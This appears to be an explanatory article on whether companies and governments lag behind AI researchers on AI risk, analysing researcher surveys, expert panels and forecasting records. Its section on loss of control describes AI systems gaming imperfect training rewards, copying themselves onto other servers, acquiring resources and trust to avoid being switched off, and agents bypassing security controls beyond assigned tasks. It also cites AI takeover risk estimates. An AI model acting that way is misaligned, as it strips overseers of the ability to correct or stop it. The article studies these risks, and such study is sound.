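# The gap between AI researchers, AI companies and governments on AI risk, and proposals to close it

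## The claim that companies and governments lag behind AI researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now sell general-purpose systems that write software, help with scientific research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Since 2023, many AI scientists, including some whose work made these systems possible, have warned that later versions could cause mass death or escape human control. This warning usually comes with a complaint that the executives who build the technology and the politicians who could restrain it take the danger less seriously than researchers do, and that both their understanding and their incentives therefore have to change. The complaint combines several claims about different groups, and each claim needs its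 own evidence.

### What the warnings are about

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, such as people no longer having any say over what happens to them. A cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week is not an existential catastrophe, however severe, because people can recover from it.

Loss of control is one possible cause of that outcome. It means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* mentions recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own) bypassed security controls and went beyond their assigned tasks. Such an episode would be existential only if nobody could ever undo it. The Windows on Theory blog post *It’s 2030 and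 we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) distinguishes loss of control from two other dangers, the misuse of AI for cyber or biological attacks and the concentration of power in a few human hands. In both of those, the AI may be doing exactly what somebody wants.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways people could lose control of AI. Its two lead authors have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The first way begins in training. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good behaviour, but the reward usually fails to capture everything they intend, and the training data never covers every situation. A system can therefore end up pursuing its target too literally, or behave well in training and pursue something else in unfamiliar circumstances. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning,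 it might acquire money, win people's trust or copy itself onto other servers, because those things help with almost any goal and make it harder to switch off. In the second way, companies, governments and militaries give up control without any plotting by the AI. They hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than people, and they drop human checks because their rivals have done so.

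The paper stated that the AI systems of the time still lacked important capabilities and that nobody knew how long it would take to develop them. It called for taking seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next.

### Who says that companies and governments lag

The strongest version of the claim is that many of the people who understand AI best think it could end in catastrophe, but companies and governments are not taking the precautions these experts recommend, which are mostly known. Its defenders argue that society cannot wait for the first disaster and learn from it, as it did with other technologies, because the worst outcomes are irreversible.

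The best-known statement of the concern is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives of three frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The criticism that others were lagging came from the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, rather than from the statement. He said in the release that the industry and governments "need to also seriously confront the risk" to human existence.

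The preamble, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reproduced, gave another purpose: to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, because people found such concerns hard to voice. This is a rather particular diagnosis. It suggests that some people already held the belief and kept quiet because they did not know who else held it. And with three chief executives on the list, plain disbelief at the top is a poor explanation for whatever those three companies did next. (Signing was cheap, of course. The sentence names no measure, budget or deadline.)

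Bengio and 24 co-authors called society's response "incommensurate" with the rapid progress that many experts expect, in a paper that circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They credited China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom with useful first steps, but objected that these were often voluntary and left out military systems and systems still in development. They also conceded that researchers lack a consensus on how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them, so their claim to be ahead rests more on concern than on knowing what to do.

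The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the claim more bluntly. Its author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. The essay argues that good safety practices exist, but companies do not apply them and governments do not enforce them. It says governments do not enforce them because most of the people who write and carry out AI policy do not believe there is a problem, and it attributes this disbelief to the fact that hardly anyone has sat down with them to explain it.

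The essay supports the first link with ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that scores companies on how they manage risk. Anthropic had the highest score, 35%. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would score 59%, 24 points more, without needing any new ideas. The rating also implies that good risk management includes much that no company does yet.

For the later links, the author sorts policymakers into four levels. Those at Level 0 know that serious people think there is a big problem, and those at Level 1 are convinced of it themselves. Policymakers at Level 2 push for action, and those at Level 3 do so even if it means some sacrifice. He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. In the US Congress, he counts 40 members, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial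 general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), and roughly three at Level 3. His team also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The string "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

These figures deserve some discounting, as the author acknowledges, because he has "skin in this game". His picture of policymakers comes largely from his own meetings. The UN search matched exact words, and according to a later note to the essay, about 7% of submissions raise loss of control in some form. The submissions also came from organisations that wanted to influence governments, so they are better evidence of what governments hear than of what they think.

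The essay and the *Science* paper propose different remedies. Bengio and colleagues think some safety problems need research breakthroughs, and they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The essay's author does not want research to stop, but he thinks an extra hour or dollar now does more good in advocacy than in research. He estimates that American AI safety work has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

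He supports this with numbers from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who has tried to estimate how far greater effort would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt describes a range of scenarios. In Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement with real enforcement and slow AI development down. Advocates use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing or pausing development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the risk of a takeover falls from about 45% under Plan D to about 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of about 84%. According to the essay, he has since raised his Plan A figure to about 19%, which makes the reduction about 58%.

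These estimates are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. The revision nearly tripled the risk that remains in the good case, though it did not change the direction of the result. The good case would also require a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that works out Plan A in detail, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, "not a prediction". Greenblatt's numbers help estimate how much political will would help if it existed, but they don't help explain why it is missing.

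### Who the "researchers" are, and who is supposed to be behind them

Surveys of "AI researchers" usually cover people who have recently published AI research, whatever their speciality. Concern within this large and mixed group extends beyond campaigners. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to one new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

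AI safety specialists are far fewer and, on the whole, far more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community of non-profits concerned mainly with existential risk, where two of the most quoted people are married to each other and many of the premises are still hotly contested. One of the two, Paul Christiano, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. His view is an outlier even among the specialists, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

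Staff of the frontier developers are sometimes counted as researchers and sometimes as part of "the companies". One example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported his warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. The other groups are also hard to separate. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, one co-author of the *Science* paper advises Google DeepMind, and another joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was finished.

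Many experts reject or doubt the extinction argument. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio recounts debating it many times with his friend Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, whose views on some of these questions are very different. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete hazards, such as the use of AI models in nuclear operations, need rigorous assessment. The magazine *WIRED* interviewed her and other experts, and Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarised the interviews. The experts disagreed about the future of AI, but most thought that safeguards were not keeping pace with it. People can believe that companies and governments lag without believing that AI will kill everyone, and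 this weaker claim has wider support.

The complaint is directed at company leaders, who decide what to train and when to release it, and at least three groups in government. Legislators write the rules. Officials draft the details, negotiate with other states and enforce the rules. Heads of government decide whether any of this is a priority, and only they can make the kind of deal that Plan A needs. A legislator who is convinced of the risk can still lose the vote, and officials may have no staff to apply a good law.

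### Three kinds of gap

A company or government that does little about a risk may not believe in it, may believe in it but have reasons not to act on it, or may want to act but lack the means.

A belief gap is a difference between what two groups think is true about AI risk. The policymakers below Level 0 in the political-will essay are an example, if its author has judged them correctly. Showing such a gap requires asking both groups the same question, with the same definitions and time span, because conduct alone will not reveal it. It also helps to know whether the doubters have heard the argument. Some of the officials in the essay had never discussed AI risk, while others had discussed it and dismissed what they heard. Briefings suit the first group. The second needs better evidence, such as tests that detect a system misbehaving, but the doubters may be right, in which case the researchers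 should change their view.

An incentive gap exists when an actor accepts that the risk is real but gains by doing something other than what it believes would be safe for everyone. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of this. It said the company warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own successors) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the Center led the statement and that it has more than 1,000 signatories. Amodei had signed the Center's own 2023 statement. The new one came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that in February the company had removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures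 were not in place.

A dropped pledge is consistent with an incentive gap but does not prove one, because the company might sincerely think that the world is safer with a cautious developer at the front. Better evidence would be a company changing its conduct when its incentives change, for instance by refusing to pause alone but pausing once its rivals are bound to do the same. More information about the danger would have little effect on a company that already recognizes it. The remedy has to change the company's incentives, through rules that apply to every competitor, legal liability or an agreement between states.

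The third kind, a capacity gap, is a lack of the staff, information, legal powers or procedures needed to act on a belief. METR is a non-profit third-party evaluator, meaning that it is independent of the developers whose models or safety practices it examines. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded, in a report of November 2026, that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. That matters a great deal to governments, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so an official alarmed by the report could not check it. Mother Jones notes that evaluators still get their access at the company's discretion. An institution with a capacity gap may have the will to act, and perhaps even a mandate, but it cannot find out what it needs to know or enforce what it has decided.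 Closing the gap requires technical staff, rights of access and duties to report, all of which Bengio and colleagues asked for.

A gap in incentives can create a gap in information. In the same example, outsiders lack the data because Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold it. One of its founders said the data could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

According to Lawfare, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, gave AI safety growing space in its joint documents for some years but has since scaled it back in favour of prosperity. The ministers may have stopped worrying, or they may be as worried as before but unwilling to hold back their own industries. We can't tell which from a joint declaration, since it records only what the seven governments were willing to publish together. A visit from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio might do some good if the ministers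 have stopped worrying, but if they are worried and afraid of falling behind, they would probably agree with him and still sign the same declaration.

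## What AI researchers say about the risks

Two large surveys of AI researchers from 2024 asked very different questions about AI, so their results can both be right even though they seem to conflict. In one, half of the researchers who answered put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. In the other, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk when asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most.

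### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The project's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those in earlier waves, so new wording is unlikely to explain changes in the answers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey project that invites people who published peer-reviewed research at leading AI venues in the previous year. The project drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, until 2023, when it expanded the list to five conferences and a journal. This method reaches people in every branch of machine learning, whether or not they have thought about catastrophe. It misses researchers who do not publish, and frontier developers have been publishing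 less at these venues.

The best-known question, which sets no deadline, is how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It covers both extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 10% while expecting nearly everybody to survive but have no say over the future. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to say that researchers see a 10% chance that AI kills us all.

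In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned the other respondents one of two similar questions, of which one covered only the next hundred years.

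AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the number of respondents, but the risk figures here come from press accounts of the release, mainly the fullest one, by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (about 10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the main extinction question, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of these people estimated the probability at 10% or more, and 26% estimated it at 25% or more.

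Other accounts give compatible numbers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the same median, a mean of 18% and the same 1,489 answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads 1%, 10% and 25% off a chart of the December 2024 results as the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which is what one would expect if 51% gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%. (Three accounts of one release are still only one measurement. They make a copying error unlikely, and that is all.)

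The median doubled in 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a smaller change in opinion. In 2023, the share of respondents giving roughly 10% or more already ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the extinction question, as IFLScience reported from the paper. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If many choose 5% and many choose 10%, the median can jump from one to the other when a few percent of respondents change their minds. It is safer to say that about half of the researchers who answered now give 10% or more, and that somewhat fewer did so a year earlier.

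The same people are often hopeful as well. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. Still, 48% of these optimists (about a third of all respondents) gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

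### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a wider population. The team, based at University College London (UCL), collected 43,325 papers posted since January 2020 in the AI sections of a large preprint repository. The papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. It received 5,318 completed surveys and analysed 4,260, excluding people who had not ticked the consent form.

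About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The survey was available only in English.

Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks were greater. The general public was much less positive. In a 2023 British government survey, 57% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought that the risks were greater. The two groups agreed much more about what could go wrong. Given a list of possible harms, both had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

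In the survey, 3,718 people also answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, about the same as worries about AI being a black box (3.8%) or being overused (3.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to long-term risks that they call speculative. In their reading, most researchers see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

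AI researchers in companies and universities gave similar answers, with a few differences. Company researchers more often agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. The paper reports no difference between the sectors on existential risk. Similar proportions in each sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are the best people to understand them. Similar shares (47% in universities and 43% in industry) also wanted AI companies to get the creator's explicit permission before training on a text or image.

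The clearest sign in this survey that working for an AI company might make people dismiss the dangers is the complaint about an over-anxious public. But most of the companies in the survey are not frontier developers, or at least the results don't separate frontier developers from other companies. A computer vision engineer at a car manufacturer has very different incentives from the head of a laboratory racing to build AGI.

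### One question asks for a probability, the other for a worry

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually end human control, and be certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. AI Impacts would record "10%" for this person, and the UCL team would record "misinformation". Every researcher could give extinction a 10% chance without any of them naming it as their greatest worry. The 3.4% figure therefore doesn't limit how likely the other 96.6% might think extinction is.

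The figure is also a narrow count of the people who worry about losing control of AI, because the coders put closely related fears in other categories. "Alignment and control" (the problem of making AI follow human values and stay under human direction) came to 4.0%, "advanced AI" (the development of superintelligent or sentient systems) to 2.0%, and "disempowerment" to 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these add up to 10.4%.

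That total is a maximum, so at most about one researcher in ten gave an answer in this area. An answer such as "superintelligence will escape our control and wipe us out" could fall into three of the four categories and be counted three times. Some answers in the survey were certainly counted more than once, since the shares of all its categories add up to about 137%. If the four categories overlapped completely, the true figure would be only 4.0%, the share of the largest, but it is probably well above that. The four categories about bad or careless use add up to 26.8%, and according to the paper nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them, so overlap removed only about two points there. Some of the answers counted towards the 10.4% are also hardly fears of catastrophe. The paper's example for "advanced AI" is a respondent who called AGI the most interesting topic, and "disempowerment"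 includes the loss of meaning that people may feel when machines do their work.

AI Impacts has also asked about worry, which allows a better test of whether the surveys conflict. In the December 2024 wave, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% about the large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said the same about authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. These respondents, too, were much more likely to see reason for serious concern about false information than about AI with badly set goals, although about half of them had given at least a 10% chance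 to extinction or something similar.

A defender of the UCL paper could still object that someone who sincerely believed in a 10% chance of human extinction would worry more about that than about deepfakes. The objection has some merit. These researchers may think the danger is decades away, or that they personally can do nothing about it. Or perhaps the number means little to them, and they gave it only because the survey asked for one. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, which matters because a belief that someone states on request and then forgets is unlikely to change what they do, whether they are a researcher or a minister.

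### Who answered, and who did not

The most common objection to such surveys is that most people invited don't respond. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. UCL reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% completed it and 4.3% gave responses that were analysed, which is why AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of its methods, gives UCL's rate as 4%. The *FAQ* also cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the expected rate was around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. Even so, the views of most people invited remain unknown.

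In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. They make up just under 4% of the people AI Impacts invited. UCL's 87% represents about 3,700 people, also just under 4% of those it invited. Neither survey establishes more than that without an assumption about the people who didn't respond, so a reader who rejects one because of its response rate has to reject the other as well.

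A survey's results can be skewed if people's beliefs affect whether they respond. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think this did not distort its 2023 results much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Women took part less often than men, but they were only around a tenth of the population, which limits the effect on the results. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia also took part less often, but those who did respond gave higher risk figures, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate of risk.

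The most persuasive evidence in AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Researchers already worried about AI may well have been more likely to reply, but removing them would not have changed the median. This evidence is limited, though, because respondents who had thought little about the subject were not giving a considered judgement on it.

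*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the question to a self-selected group, people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40 to 60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The comparison is rough because the wording and answer format differed somewhat. Still, if AI Impacts' respondents were mainly people drawn to the topic by fear, their answers would probably be closer to these figures than to 5 or 10%.

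Bias in the other direction is harder to rule out, since some researchers refuse to answer because they dislike the survey. AI Impacts knows of a few cases, and a "tiny informal poll" suggested that they might be something like 10% of non-respondents, though the project doubts the share is that high. Suppose it is, all of these researchers would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share giving at least 10% in the latest wave would then drop from 51% to about 46%, and the median would fall below 10%, though the general picture would stay the same. UCL's results have had less scrutiny of this kind. The UCL researchers assume some self-selection, and AI Impacts notes that they do not appear to report any attempt to measure it.

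### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks several questions in more than one way to see whether the wording matters, and sometimes it matters a great deal. In the clearest case, some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The table shows the years by which the respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each. The figures for the first three waves are from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last are from Portfolio.

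| Wave | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap was 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, when respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, they put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 17 years away. When they were given a year and asked for the probability, the answer was 34 years. A politician who quotes one of these dates as what researchers expect is choosing one of several answers, probably without knowing it.

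Answers to the extinction questions varied much less. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 38% comes from a question about how good or bad human-level AI would be overall, which mentioned extinction only as an example of the worst category. AI Impacts also tested whether context affected the answers by asking half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before mentioning extinction.

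All of these versions mention extinction and ask for a number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to this kind of framing, and O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for predictions, as though they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question without that prompt, existential risk was one small worry among fifty. AI Impacts, in its reply, also takes up the possibility that people with no practice in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something more like 0.01%.

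AI Impacts says the survey's numbers are useful because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and if this were true the public could relax. It does not claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts. The survey is good evidence that the assumption is wrong, because many ordinary AI researchers, when asked directly, decline to call the risk negligible. Whether they "really" mean 5% or 10% matters little for that purpose, but a policy that depends on the exact number would need far better evidence.

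The last complaint is about the sponsors. Scientific American linked AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. The movement's critics say this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. AI Impacts answers that it gains little from pleasing funders because money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. That is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that somebody bent the results. But a research team's outlook more often shows in its choice of questions, so each survey is best read with its questions in mind. A group concerned about extinction will ask about it, while the UCL team, which studies the relationship between technology and society, asked about fairness,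 training data and public participation, and described existential risks as speculative in the same paper.

### What specialists in AI risk say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), unlike the two surveys, was designed for people who study the dangers of AI professionally. It is a Delphi study. A panel of experts answered the same questions in three rounds and could revise their judgements after seeing how the rest of the panel had answered. Of the 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 231 had produced at least three substantial works on it. About 45% of those who named their type of employer were at universities. Twelve worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies.

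The Delphi panel estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if there were no further safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack on the banking system could qualify without killing anyone. The estimate differs from AI Impacts' 10% figure because it concerns a much smaller disaster than extinction, has a much nearer deadline and explicitly assumes no further safeguards.

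The specialists' priorities also differ from those of general researchers. They saw the greatest danger of catastrophe in AI systems that gain harmful capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves, and in people using AI to build cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The race to develop AI was also among their top five risks, and their list included the concentration of power and misinformation, which ranked high in both large surveys. People choose to work on AI risk partly because it worries them, so specialists can be expected to be more alarmed than other AI researchers, and their views do not represent the field as a whole.

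The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also asked experts who is responsible for dealing with each risk. It divided responsibility into three parts: how far an actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk, and how much it contributes to the harm. The experts pointed to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, the two groups that the researchers' advocates accuse of lagging. An actor may rate high on one part and low on another. For example, a government with a strong duty to lead but very little technical skill has a capacity gap.

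### Where researchers agree and where they split

Across these studies, researchers agree most clearly that AI safety deserves more research. In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more of it, and the 2023 wave also found broad agreement. Researchers also accept some responsibility for what their systems do. Two thirds of UCL's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. A majority also thought the technology industry has too much influence over which research gets done.

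Many AI researchers also expect AI to do both great good and great harm. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. A researcher with this view could sign both a warning about extinction and an appeal for more AI funding without contradiction.

Researchers have no consensus on the size of the most extreme risk. A quarter of the respondents in December 2024 put it at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which is fair on this question but too strong overall, given the support for safety research. Even 1% would be a high probability for such an outcome, and a reader of his article commented that 2% and 17% would call for very similar policies. Still, no executive or politician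 can be said to disagree with the researchers' estimate, because researchers have no single estimate.

Researchers also disagree about where the technology is going. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. People who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5% against 1%), and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and the median answer was an even chance that the argument was broadly right. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, among 25 leading researchers interviewed, academics were more sceptical of such explosive growth than researchers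 at frontier companies.

The most important split for policy is over how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

Those answers are nearly two years old, and opinion may have moved since. The only sign of this among recent surveys is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online poll of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews, carried out between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. The "more than half" for slowing or stopping that Sandle reported apparently comes from the same poll, in which case it also includes those who wanted a complete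 stop. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

The poll deserves little weight. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points in each direction, and people who answer an online poll are not a random sample. It also took place about a month after Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, when warnings about AI were getting heavy news coverage. The poll may have recorded a lasting change in opinion or a temporary one, and only another large survey could show which.

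The December 2024 figures therefore remain the best evidence of researchers' views on the speed of AI development. They suggest that whether a government lags behind researchers depends on the policy. At most 28% of these researchers would have agreed with a government that saw no need for more safety research, but 63% preferred the current pace of AI development or a faster one, so most would have supported a refusal to slow it.

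## Whether AI researchers' views are a sound guide for policy

Surveys can show what AI researchers believe, but not whether policymakers who disagree should change their minds. Governments rely on engineers for advice about bridges and on doctors for advice about vaccines, partly because both professions have a long record that outsiders can check. AI researchers have only a short record of forecasting AI, and no one has a record of forecasting human extinction.

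### Why leaders might defer to researchers

Researchers know how AI systems work and how they fail, including failures that don't appear in product launches. Some see new results months before the public does. Those at universities usually have less money at stake than the executives whose companies sell the systems. These are good reasons for ministers, who can't inspect training runs themselves, to trust researchers more than the people selling the systems.

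There is some evidence that experts' views differ by employer. For the Pew Research Center study *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Perhaps a company salary makes people more trusting, or distrustful people avoid working for companies, or company staff have seen precautions that outsiders haven't. Whatever the reason, a government advised only by company experts will hear a more reassuring account than one that also consults academics.

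Few AI researchers have both early knowledge of frontier systems and independence from the companies that build them. Most people who see frontier results early work for a frontier developer. University researchers are more independent, but they often first see a new system when the public does. A government that wants to rely on researchers' advice therefore has to choose between inside knowledge and independence, or find a way to get both.

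### Building AI and forecasting it

A person can be very good at training language models and have little idea what those models will be able to do in five years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. They included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, so the results can be used to compare subject knowledge with skill at prediction. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

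By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, covers AI systems' scores on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts had given the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

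Both groups underestimated AI, though the experts did so by less. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect more from technology, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on carbon capture, but a handful of questions is too few to establish this.

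Individual participants of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A politician who wants to know where AI is going should therefore trust the median forecast of many researchers over the opinion of the most famous researcher available.

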